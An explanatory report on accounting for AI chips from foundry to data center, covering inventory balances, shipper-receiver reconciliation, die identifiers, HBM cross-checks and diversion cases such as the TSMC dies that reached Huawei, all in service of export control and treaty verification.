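# Accounting for AI chips from fabrication to data center to detect diversion

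## What chip accountancy is and why it was proposed

Chip accountancy means keeping matched records of how many AI chips companies make, sell, install and retire, so that chips missing from the declared inventories show up as a discrepancy. The method comes from nuclear safeguards, under which states declare the nuclear material on their territory and international inspectors check the declarations on site. For AI chips it is still mostly a proposal. Researchers have sketched international versions since 2023. A proposal for the Commerce Department to track AI chips was before the US Senate in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

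An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models, which mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. Common examples are Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the B200. One H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars, and AI companies use thousands of them. Because accelerators differ so much in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit that rates each chip by its 8-bit operations per second relative to one H100. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, converts 400 of Nvidia's older A100s to only 126 H100e. Inspectors in a server room count individual chips, but H100e is a better measure of how much a missing batch matters.

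Nvidia designs the H100, an AI chip, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it, printing many copies of the circuit side by side on a round silicon wafer. The wafer is cut into individual pieces called dies, some of which don't work. A packaging plant joins a working die to stacks of fast memory to make the finished accelerator, which is what "chip" means in most counts. Accelerators go onto circuit boards, typically in groups of eight, and a manufacturer such as Supermicro or Dell builds the boards into servers. Each server is shipped, sometimes through a distributor, to a data center, where technicians mount it in a rack and connect power, cooling and network cables. It may run there for years before the owner resells or scraps it. The unit to be counted therefore changes from wafer to die to package to server, and the goods change hands several times.

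### The balance

The core of the method is one equation:

chips made = chips held + chips retired

"Held" covers every working chip in a warehouse, truck or rack, and "retired" covers chips that have been destroyed or have permanently failed. For example, if manufacturers reported making a million chips, owners declared holding 940,000 and 40,000 had been retired, 20,000 would be missing.

That shortfall is evidence that something is wrong, but it could have several causes. A clerk may have entered a shipment twice, an owner may have scrapped broken boards without reporting it, or someone may have diverted the chips, which means moving them to a place or an owner other than the one declared or authorized. If each handover is on record, investigators at least know to ask the last recorded holder.

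The equation cannot reveal the diversion of a chip that was never included in the production count, so the method depends on the count on the left side being complete.

### Enforcing export controls

The more immediate use is enforcing US export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. In stages, these controls gave people a reason to smuggle.

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of chips above certain performance thresholds, including the A100 and H100. Nvidia then released the A800 and H800, which differed mainly in a slower link between chips, cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 BIS set new thresholds that covered these models too, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes this sequence. On April 9, 2025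 the government told Nvidia that H20 exports to China also needed a license. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments that it no longer had a use for (NVIDIA 2025).

Each step shrank the legal supply while Chinese demand stayed strong. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips could resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips with computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025.

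Whether an Nvidia chip in China is contraband depends on its model and the date it crossed the border. An A800 could be shipped there legally without a license in early 2023, but not a year later. Chinese buyers also lawfully imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, about 220,000 H100e, before the April 2025 license requirement. Finding American accelerators in China therefore proves little by itself, and accounts meant for export control have to record the type and date as well as the number of chips.

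The United States has since loosened some of its export controls. In August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for the more powerful H200 with case-by-case review. The rule also includes a limited form of chip accountancy, in which an applicant must report how many units of the product it has shipped to US customers, and total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half that number.

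Export licenses are a poor substitute for a count of chips, however, because treating approvals as deliveries would badly overstate China's stock. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that records released by a House committee in November 2026 show approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, all marked as approved but not shipped. In July, the head of BIS had told Congress that H200 exports to China were still minimal, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

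The most advanced chips remain off limits to China. The latest change, an interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, tightens controls by requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The stated reason is the risk of diversion, and qualifying US-headquartered buyers are excluded. The rule also restricts renting computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

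### Verifying an international agreement

The other, more speculative use is to verify international agreements on AI. If several governments agreed to limit the training of very large AI models, or to run particular safety tests before releasing them, each would worry that the others were breaking the agreement in an undeclared data center. Training at that scale takes thousands of accelerators, so a government that could account for all its accelerators would give the others strong evidence that it had no such data center.

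How far accounts alone would go toward enforcing a rule depends on the rule. The term "chip tracking" is often used for three separate jobs. Counting establishes how many chips exist and how many each owner has, location tracking establishes where each chip is, and monitoring of use establishes what the chips compute. An owner's total can balance even if a tenth of the chips are in the wrong country, and every chip can be in its recorded location while a forbidden customer rents it over the internet.

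*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies the checks that different rules require. To verify a cap on the computing power a party may own, a verifier needs the party's declaration and assurance that no large undeclared clusters exist, but does not need to know how the chips are used. A ban on some kind of training is much harder to verify because the verifier must also establish what the declared chips are used for. Chip accountancy provides most of what is needed to verify a cap, but only the groundwork for verifying a training ban.

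Export controls also cover both where chips are and how they are used. Smuggling servers into China changes the number of chips at a location, which an inventory can track. But even an exact inventory would not reveal a breach of the new restriction on renting, which applies when a data center provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of computing power, equal to roughly 760 H100s.

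### Where the idea came from

Two papers from 2023 set out the idea, intending it more for treaties than for customs work. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for distrustful parties to check each other's training runs. AI chips would occasionally save snapshots of the model they were training. A verifier would later pick chips at random, read their snapshots and compare them with the training that the developer had declared. This works only if the verifier has a complete list of chips, since a developer could otherwise train on a secret stockpile. The scheme therefore needed what Shavit called a chip-owner directory.

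Tracking for the directory would start at the factory. Shavit thought the world's total output of cutting-edge chips might be fairly easy to establish, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips at 14 nanometers or below, the grade that efficient training requires. Monitors would watch production there, possibly with continuous video of key machines, much as inspectors oversee the making of nuclear fuel. Wafers are then cut and packaged at a larger and more scattered set of plants, so Shavit wanted secure, verifiable transport at every step, with the most recent holder responsible for anything that went missing. Once a chip reached its final owner, the directory would record its unique identifier under that owner's name, and the entry would be updated if the chip was resold or broke. Individuals who buy a few chips could be exempt, as long as their share stayed small.

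The plan is more convincing on factories than on what happens after the sale. Shavit covers the later stage only briefly, observing that data-center operators, who buy most of these chips, are well placed to track and report transfers. But diversion has been a problem after the sale. Every diversion case known to Epoch AI by April 2026 went through middlemen, and US authorities have been investigating one operator, the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed, on suspicion of diverting chips itself.

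*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) supplied the term "AI chip accounting" and a fuller design. An appendix describes a hypothetical treaty that would require states to report every cutting-edge AI chip on their territory to an international organization, including its location, specifications and identifier. States would also have to report the machines that make the chips. Data-center chips would be allowed only in production plants, data centers, storage or destruction facilities, or in time-limited transit between them. Baker presented this as a test of feasibility, not a recommendation.

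The appendix then lists ways a state might cheat. A state could understate a factory's output, hide extra machines inside a declared factory, or build a secret factory. It could take chips from a data center, warehouse or truck, or report chips as melted down but keep them. Baker matched each method with at least two ways to detect it, most of which have a precedent in nuclear arms control, and tentatively judged the whole system highly reliable.

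The nuclear record supports part of that confidence. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest version of the nonproliferation system, and no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. The earlier version, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. Baker counted four countries where the International Atomic Energy Agency, which runs the inspections, investigated what proved to be secret sites. In three of them, the lead came mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. The fourth was Iraq, where inspectors had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. Nuclear accounting therefore seems to have protected declared material well but done little to expose secret plants. Chip accounting would probably have the same strength and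 weakness, and it would start after large-scale diversion had already begun.

### Why count chips and not data or algorithms

AI development also depends on training data, algorithms, skilled people, electricity and sometimes cooling water. A regulator could in principle keep accounts of any of these. Baker and colleagues compared them by how specific each resource is to large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up, two properties that can make oversight less intrusive.

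| Input | Specific to large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| High-end AI chips | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Cooling water | No | Varies |

Among the inputs to AI development, only chips are both specialized and practical to track. Algorithms are about as specialized, but they are information that people can easily copy without removing the original, so comparing the amount made with the amount held is meaningless. Large-scale electricity use is conspicuous, but auditing it means examining every other large consumer, and a developer can spread the load over several sites. An inspector auditing accelerators has much less reason to examine unrelated businesses.

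Thousands of AI chips running together need a large building and a lot of power and cooling, so a big cluster is hard to operate in secret. The same chips in boxes fit into an ordinary warehouse and are fairly easy to move. This is one reason to keep records from the factory onward instead of searching for chips afterward.

Such records are practical because few factories can make advanced chips, whereas people write algorithms and collect text in too many places to list. Other countries can learn of new factories by watching sales of the lithography machines that print the circuits. The factories are not all under the same government, though. Huawei has its Ascend accelerators made in Chinese plants, and a count that covered only Nvidia's suppliers would miss them.

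## How records are reconciled to reveal missing chips

Each company that handles AI chips can keep records of its own stock, since nobody can count all the world's chips at once. An auditor can then check those records against a count of the chips on the company's shelves and in its racks, and against the records of the companies it trades with.

### The balance for one holder

For one holder over one period, such as a data center over a quarter, the account looks like this:

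book inventory = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − verified retirements

unaccounted-for chips = book inventory − physical inventory

The book inventory is the number of chips the holder should have at the end of the period, and the physical inventory is the number found in a count. Suppose a data center starts the quarter with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000, ships 500 to another site and scraps 50. Its book inventory is 11,450. If a count finds 11,438, the difference is 12 chips, and any of these whose absence staff cannot explain are unaccounted for.

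Operators of nuclear plants reconcile their uranium and plutonium records in the same way, a practice called nuclear material accountancy. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Safeguards Glossary* calls the difference between book and physical inventory "material unaccounted for".

Retirements need to be verified because a holder who has secretly sold 50 chips could report them as scrapped, and the books would balance. The IAEA lists overstated discards, overstated shipments, and understated receipts among the known ways to conceal a diversion. Each lowers the book inventory to match what is left. A retirement should therefore count only after someone other than the holder has confirmed it, and broken chips in a storeroom should stay on the books until then.

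After the count, the physical inventory becomes the opening inventory of the next period. This is practical, but it means the data center would start the next quarter at 11,438, and its 12 missing chips would not affect any later balance. If someone stole 12 chips every quarter, each balance would show only a small gap. The IAEA therefore also has a cumulative measure, which adds up the differences over several periods. With 12 chips stolen every quarter, it would reach 48 after a year. Honest mistakes often go in both directions and partly cancel out, whereas repeated theft keeps increasing the total.

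Each account also needs a boundary. The IAEA draws its accounting areas so that operators can determine every transfer across the boundary and the whole stock inside it. For chips, the natural boundary is probably a single building. If a cloud company kept one account for twenty data centers, 500 chips could move from Ohio to Malaysia without changing the balance. If chips went missing, investigators would have twenty places to search.

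### Comparing the shipper's record with the receiver's

A holder's balance relies on the holder's own entries, so a dishonest buyer can leave out a delivery. If the buyer sends 1,000 chips straight on to someone else without logging them, the chips are in neither the book inventory nor the physical one, and the account balances. But the vendor's records still show 1,000 chips leaving for that buyer. A second test compares what the shipper reports sending with what the receiver reports getting. The IAEA runs this test on nuclear material, both within and between countries, and sends states the results twice a year with requests for any follow-up information.

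In an invented example, a vendor ships 100,000 chips in a quarter and its buyers log 99,400, so 600 are missing. According to carrier tracking data, 350 were still on the way when the quarter ended. Buyers refused another 150 because of damaged packaging, and the vendor's warehouse logged their return.

100,000 shipped − 99,400 logged = 600 missing

600 − 350 in transit − 150 returned = 100 to explain

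Each deduction needs its own evidence. Missing chips are easy to label "in transit", so the 350 chips listed that way should appear in the next quarter's receipts. If 20 of them never arrive, the number of unexplained chips rises from 100 to 120. It also matters how the original 100 are spread across buyers. A shortfall of one or two chips at each of 60 buyers looks like careless scanning. If one buyer is 100 chips short and the other 59 match exactly, an investigator would check that buyer first.

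*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an auditor could check the license and export filing against the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the receiving warehouse's intake records. Because chips often pass through many small resellers, following every one is not feasible, so the auditor would trace a random sample. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of these checks as low because people can forge papers and hide behind obscure corporate structures.

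BIS currently has better records of chip shipments than of the chips buyers still hold. License applications and export filings list quantities and end users, but the totals cover everything shipped over time, and chips may since have moved or broken. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the general US record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs. They say data centers with a special authorization to receive chips are an exception and must keep such logs and report twice a year. For most other buyers, BIS would have to request inventory records to compare with its shipment records.

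*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coarser form of reconciliation for a treaty. National authorities would collect several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server manufacturers, and compare them with the computing clusters that owners had declared. The proposal argues that even a secret government project will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

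The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the two records are independent. A vendor's employee and a buyer who plan a diversion together can report the same false number. A record from a carrier or customs agency makes this harder, because the conspirators must either falsify that record too or keep their own numbers consistent with it.

### Matching individual chips

All of this arithmetic uses totals, and errors in a total can cancel out. In the invented example, suppose one buyer had scanned a pallet of 200 chips twice. The 99,400 entries would then represent only 99,200 chips, and the vendor and buyers would have 300 chips to explain instead of 100.

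An auditor can compare lists of chips to identify which ones are missing and who last had them. The blogger nacicankaya distinguishes this from knowing how much computing power is missing, which is all that totals can show. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, nacicankaya describes a standard electronic identifier that a factory burns into each die. It typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on that wafer. Servers also have serial numbers on printed labels.

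A data center's chip count can match its books even when listed chips are missing. Suppose the books list 4,000 chips and staff count 4,000, but when staff read the identifiers, they find only 3,960 of the listed chips. In place of the other 40, the racks hold 30 chips whose identifiers are not on the list and 10 whose identifiers duplicate those of other chips in the same room.

This comparison produces three kinds of signal:

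| Signal | What the auditor finds | Possible innocent cause | Possible sign of diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing identifier | On the holder's list but not on site | A technician removed a faulty chip and did not record it | The holder sold or moved the chip |
| Unexpected identifier | On site but not on the holder's list | A technician installed a replacement and did not record it | The holder borrowed a chip to fill a gap |
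| Duplicated identifier | On two chips, or at two sites at once | Someone scanned a chip twice | Someone copied a label onto a substitute |

If the holder's own list contains no duplicates, the signals add up to the familiar gap:

unaccounted-for chips = missing − unexpected − duplicated

Here "duplicated" counts only the extra copies. In the example, the balance is 40 − 30 − 10 = 0, although 40 chips are missing.

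Repairs can cause some of these mismatches in any working data center. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 4,000 chips would replace 18 a year. Each swap that technicians forgot to record would leave one missing identifier and one unexpected identifier. Repairs could therefore explain some of the 40 missing chips, but probably not all of them unless the records were more than two years out of date.

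To interpret an unexpected identifier, the auditor has to check it against other sites' lists. If it belongs to another data center, the chip may have moved without paperwork, or the owner may have borrowed it for the day of the count. If it is on nobody's list, either someone kept the chip out of the records or the label is false. Only someone with both lists would notice an identifier that appears in both Singapore and Texas. Avellar and Grunewald therefore favor a chip registry, a central list of identifiers and owners that BIS could check separate reports against.

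The auditor also has to look for both missing and undeclared chips. In one inspection under Baker's hypothetical treaty, inspectors choose identifiers from the list and ask to see those chips, which reveals missing ones. In another, they count the chips in a server room and look up the identifiers of some of them, which reveals unexpected ones. An auditor who worked only from the list would miss a rack of undeclared chips beside the declared ones.

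### Why the counts still disagree

Some nuclear plants can never balance their plutonium accounts exactly, because operators have to measure plutonium in liquids and powders, and some of it sticks to the pipes. For a plant that reprocesses plutonium, the IAEA expects the balance to have an uncertainty of about 1% (one standard deviation). If the plant handled 800 kilograms, that would be 8 kilograms, roughly the amount the agency thinks might be enough to make a bomb.

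Chips come in whole numbers, so a careful count of 4,000 accelerators involves no measurement error. The same is true of the sealed fuel assemblies at a power reactor, for which the IAEA's rule is that the gap between the records and the count should be zero. Any other result points to a problem that someone should investigate, though it may be just a bookkeeping mistake.

Bookkeeping mistakes will be common, and many will come from cut-off dates. A vendor may close its books on March 31 while a shipment is in the air, and the buyer may log it on April 3. The gap disappears once the next quarter's figures come in. Companies can avoid much of this confusion by closing their books on the same day and listing chips in transit separately. A dishonest site can also use timing as an excuse, claiming that it shipped a missing chip the day before. Baker suggests requiring sites to hold chips for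 a minimum period before shipping them on, so that inspectors can always examine enough of the stock.

Other errors come from data entry. A mistyped serial number produces one missing identifier and one unexpected identifier that differ by a character, which software can easily spot. The correction must also be recorded, however, or an employee could overwrite entries to hide a discrepancy. Nuclear operators have to identify the earlier entry that each correction changes, and chip holders could follow the same rule.

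Mismatched units can produce the largest false gaps. Suppose a vendor sells 8,000 chips to a server manufacturer, which builds them into 1,000 servers with eight chips each. If the buyer's clerk logs 1,000 units, 7,000 chips will appear to be missing when that entry is compared with the vendor's records. Multiplying the clerk's count by eight corrects the error only if every server has eight chips.

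A better solution is to record the assembly as it happens. When nuclear operators regroup material into new batches, they report the decrease in the old batches and the matching increase in the new ones at the same time. Similarly, a server manufacturer could make one entry that removes eight chip identifiers from its parts stock and attaches them to one server's serial number. The auditor could then count either chips or servers and get consistent results, as long as later repairs were also recorded.

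Many of these errors leave a recognizable pattern. A gap caused by a late shipment closes when the shipment arrives, a mistyped serial number produces one missing chip and one unexpected chip, and logging eight-chip servers as single units produces gaps in multiples of seven. With item-level records, an auditor can resolve many of these errors before judging whether the remaining gap is large enough to raise an alarm.

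### What a balanced account can miss

Even when the records and the count agree perfectly, three possibilities remain. One is that some chips were never recorded. Someone reading identifiers may notice an unrecorded chip in a declared server room, but nobody will notice one in a secret building.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, therefore separate tracking new chips from finding existing chips that their owners never declared. The second task requires other evidence, such as satellite images, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that governments may also be able to influence companies under their jurisdiction to falsify records. If a chip maker and its customer both left out the same 5,000 chips, their records would still match.

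The physical count may also be false. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes borrowing material from another facility during an inspection and replacing missing items with dummies. *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 Department of Justice announcement, describes an alleged case of dummies being used in place of AI servers. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. According to the indictment, the company had servers repackaged after delivery and sent to China, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks in spring 2025.

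If that account is right, comparing shipments with receipts would probably not have revealed the diversion, because the servers did reach the buyer. A physical count should have exposed it, but prosecutors allege that the defendants prepared for inspections by filling warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas, and that two men moved labels and serial-number stickers onto some of them. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that one of the three people charged, contractor Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts.

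The alleged scheme shows that auditors can't rely on an identifier read from a sticker, because someone can move the sticker to other equipment. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check whether equipment works and look for signs of label tampering. For stronger confirmation, they suggest attestation, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. A dummy server would fail this check because it has no working chip.

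Attestation does not help if the chip is genuine and in the right place but a forbidden customer is renting it over the internet. To detect this, an auditor needs records of customers as well as chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer, a check that export enforcement does not currently use.

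## Counting chips at the foundry and packaging plant

All of these balances start from the number of chips made, which no single company can supply. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, discards many of its dies and may store others before a packaging plant turns the rest into accelerators. A production count has to account for every die, whether discarded, stored or packaged.

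### From wafer to finished chip

Production starts when the foundry releases a batch of blank wafers, called a lot, into the plant. The foundry's control system logs each wafer along with its design and the customer who ordered it. The wafers then go through hundreds of steps over two or three months. Technicians scrap the few that break or turn out defective.

When a wafer comes off the line, a tester touches probes to each die and records whether it works. A saw then cuts the wafer apart, and the foundry discards the dies that failed. When a die is only partly faulty, designers often switch off the faulty section and sell the die in a slower product, so which dies count as good is partly a commercial decision.

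Working dies go either to packaging or into storage, known as a die bank. At the packaging plant, machines place each die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that accelerators need, on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC calls its version of this process CoWoS. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains a dataset on AI chip components, allows about eight weeks for packaging, final assembly and testing. It assumes that 95–99% of packages survive the more mature form of CoWoS. When a package fails, the plant throws away both the die and the memory.

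Finished chips may also go unsold for a while. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI uses. An auditor who compared chips made with chips sold would have found a gap of that size even if no chips were missing.

| Step | What the plant can record | What could drop out of the account |
|---|---|---|
| Starting wafers | Lot, wafer number, design, customer | Wafers scrapped partway through |
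| Testing dies | Pass or fail for each position on the wafer | Low-grade dies, or working dies marked as failed |
| Keeping good dies | Dies sent to packaging or put in storage | Dies stored for months or years |
| Packaging | Dies and memory stacks used, packages that failed | Working dies reported as lost in failed packages |
| Final testing and shipping | Grade, serial number, customer | Rejects, samples and unsold chips |

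### How yield creates doubt, and how test records remove it

Suppose a foundry starts 10,000 wafers, each with room for 60 accelerator dies.

10,000 wafers × 60 dies = 600,000 candidate dies

If a foundry makes 600,000 dies, it has 360,000 good ones at a 60% yield and 390,000 at a 65% yield. Uncertainty of five percentage points in the yield therefore makes the number of good dies uncertain by 30,000. At $30,000 per finished chip, those dies would become $900 million worth of accelerators.

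Someone outside the foundry may be uncertain about the yield by far more than five percentage points. Epoch AI puts typical yields for advanced chips at 50–85%, with larger dies at the lower end. An outsider who knew only the number of wafers and that range would estimate between 300,000 and 510,000 good dies.

The foundry itself has no need to estimate, because its testers produced a result for every position on every wafer. Adding up the passes gives an exact figure. Say it is 390,000. If the packaging plant then used 380,000 of those dies and lost 3% of them, every good die has a place in the account:

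good dies = finished chips + dies in storage + dies lost in packaging

390,000 = 368,600 + 10,000 + 11,400

With die-by-die records, the main remaining risk is that someone falsifies them. A manager who wanted to hide 10,000 working dies could record them as failures. The recorded yield would fall from 65% to 63.3%, too small a drop to look unusual. To catch this, auditors would have to check the scrap as well as the good dies. If the 10,000 working dies were still among the 220,000 rejects, retesting 100 rejects at random would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one. If someone had already removed them, the scrap would be 10,000 dies short. The manager could make up the difference with broken dies from elsewhere, so auditors would also want to be able to identify individual dies.

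### The identifier inside each die

An electronic identifier in the die records its lot, wafer and position. As nacicankaya explains, the foundry writes it during the wafer test by blowing one-time fuses in the silicon. An inspector can read it years later through four or five test pins on the circuit board, using an inexpensive adapter and without opening the chip's package. If a chip in a server has the identifier of a die that the foundry listed as scrap, the inspector has found a false entry in the test records.

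The identifier is hard to alter because a blown fuse cannot be restored. Someone with electrical access could blow more fuses, but the corrupted number would probably match nothing in the foundry's records, which would be suspicious. To write a number of their choice, forgers would have to strip off the package with acid or tools, rebuild the circuit with a focused ion beam and repackage the chip. A laboratory can look for signs of repackaging in the bonds, materials and surface. Acid residue should also be detectable, although nacicankaya found no published work that tests this for tampered chips.

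The identifier is much safer than a sticker, but it is not secret, so someone could build a dummy that returns a copied number through the test pins. Ruling this out requires attestation. Some failed dies may also be too damaged to return a number.

Some accelerators contain more than one processor die. A B200 has two, so an auditor who counted die identifiers would count every B200 twice. The packaging plant therefore has to record which dies went into which package. Those records also link the foundry's wafer-level accounts to the serial numbers that buyers see.

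### A fingerprint of the foundry's records

Identifiers are useful for accounting only if the foundry's list of them is reliable, and an employee helping smugglers could delete entries. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of manufacturing secrets. nacicankaya cites the case as evidence that insiders are a real risk, and proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its chip records.

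The fingerprint depends on a hash function, a calculation that turns any data into a short string of characters. Changing one digit of the data produces a completely different string. TSMC would compute a hash for each chip's identifier, join the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one hash was left. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree and the last hash its root. A million identifiers would take 20 rounds, because each round halves the number of hashes. TSMC would publish a new root whenever it added a batch and keep the identifiers private. Web browsers already use Merkle trees to check public logs of website security certificates.

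If inspectors later received the full list, they could recompute the root. A match would show that nobody had added, removed or changed an entry since TSMC published the root. TSMC could also prove that a particular chip was on the list by revealing its entry and about 20 hashes, without disclosing the other entries. The proof is more persuasive if the root dates from before any dispute, which is why nacicankaya wants TSMC to publish one soon.

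A matching root does not show where a chip is now, or that the list was complete and accurate when TSMC made the fingerprint. It would not reveal dies that someone left out beforehand, and even an honest foundry can record false information that a customer gave it. nacicankaya considers a list that was false from the start a contrived worry, since a government would have had to arrange secret production early and pressure TSMC without anyone noticing. That may be right about a government plot, but it does not address false information from customers.

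The proposal also assumes that TSMC has a complete record to publish. This is nacicankaya's inference from the age of the identifier standard and the foundry's need to trace defects, and TSMC has not been shown to confirm it.

### Memory and packaging as a second count

Someone who controlled a foundry's records could falsify every count described so far. Counting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides a more independent check because other companies make it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) names SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as suppliers. Almost all HBM and advanced packaging goes into AI chips. By contrast, the four leading American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) use only about a tenth of the world's most advanced logic wafers, which contain processor dies. A secret order of accelerator dies could go unnoticed among phone chips in a wafer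 total, but most accelerators would still need HBM.

The check works backward from the declared number of chips:

memory stacks needed = chips × stacks per chip ÷ share of packages that survive

An H100 has five working memory stacks, an H200 has six, and a B200 or B300 has eight. If a designer declared a million B200s and 3% of packages failed, it would have needed about 8.25 million stacks. If the memory makers had delivered 8.65 million, the extra 400,000 would be enough for another 48,500 chips at the same failure rate. The extra stacks might be in storage, where an auditor could count them. The auditor would also have to record the type of stack, because a B300's eight stacks hold 288 gigabytes and a B200's hold 192.

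A similar calculation for packaging divides the number of chips by how many fit on one packaging wafer and by the share that survive, which gives the number of wafers needed. A plant's capacity is more a ceiling on output than a count, since some machines may be idle. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98–99% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity around the turn of 2025, which left very little room for a large undeclared order. By the last quarter of 2025 they were using 84%, and the other 16% was either idle or serving other customers.

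Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists checking estimates of chip sales as one purpose of the dataset. The public figures seem to have detected a real stockpile in at least one case. Epoch AI's *FAQ* reports that about 38% of the world's HBM supply for the last quarter of 2024 was not assigned to any of the four designers. This fits reports that Chinese companies were buying memory before new US controls took effect. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone.

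But public data are much too coarse to find a few thousand missing chips. In 2025 the four designers used about 90% of an HBM market worth $35 billion, which leaves $3.5 billion. Epoch AI values Samsung's 7 million stacks at about $1.4 billion, or $200 each. At that price, the remainder would buy 17.5 million stacks, enough for more than 2 million chips with eight stacks each. Newer memory costs more, but even at three times the price, the remainder would buy enough for about 700,000 chips. It also includes purchases by other designers, stored parts, unused capacity and errors in the estimates. Auditors with the memory makers' delivery records would avoid most of this uncertainty.

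They would still have to watch for memory that leaves inside other products. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, say in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that two companies supplied China with non-functional chips containing HBM. The analysts believe this trade stopped after they exposed it. Those HBM stacks would have looked like parts of finished products in the accounts.

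### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

The largest known failure at this stage had little to do with yield or scrap: dies that TSMC made ended up in Huawei's Ascend 910B processor. Huawei had lost its access to TSMC under US rules in 2020, and earlier reports had attributed the die to a Chinese foundry, but in October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found that TSMC had made it. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*, the Chinese chip designer Sophgo had ordered a closely similar die from TSMC, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo.

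TechSpot, citing Reuters and its unnamed sources, reports that Huawei gave the design to Sophgo, which passed it to TSMC. Sophgo denies any business relationship with Huawei and says it gave TSMC evidence of this.

Estimates of the number of dies vary. US officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, put the number of chips matching Sophgo's design at nearly 3 million, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. Patel and colleagues say that Huawei received more than 2.9 million.

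The 2.9 million units are dies, although headlines often call them chips. Huawei's newer accelerator, the 910C, combines two dies, so they would make at most 1.45 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had also obtained 13 million foreign memory stacks, enough for a similar number of 910Cs (1.6 million). Comparing the two stockpiles could have helped show what the dies were for, but much of the memory arrived in December 2024, after TSMC had stopped shipping the dies.

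According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei kept the dies in a die bank that supported its production through 2024 and 2025. In October 2025, a year after the discovery, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had also found TSMC dies in several 910Cs. Accounting that started with finished accelerators would have missed the stored dies until Huawei used them.

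A perfect count at TSMC would not have prevented any of this. If the reported account is right, the foundry could have recorded every die and its position on the wafer, and published a fingerprint of the whole list, and the list would still have shown the wrong customer. The diversion might have been discovered if someone had asked Sophgo to show what it had done with nearly 3 million large dies, or had compared the order with the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made itself.

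The US government responded on November 11, 2024 by ordering TSMC to stop shipping China chips made with 7-nanometer or more advanced processes, according to PhoneArena. It blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, according to Verdict. In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more to settle an export control investigation. US rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the transactions that violate them.

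### What foundries now have to report

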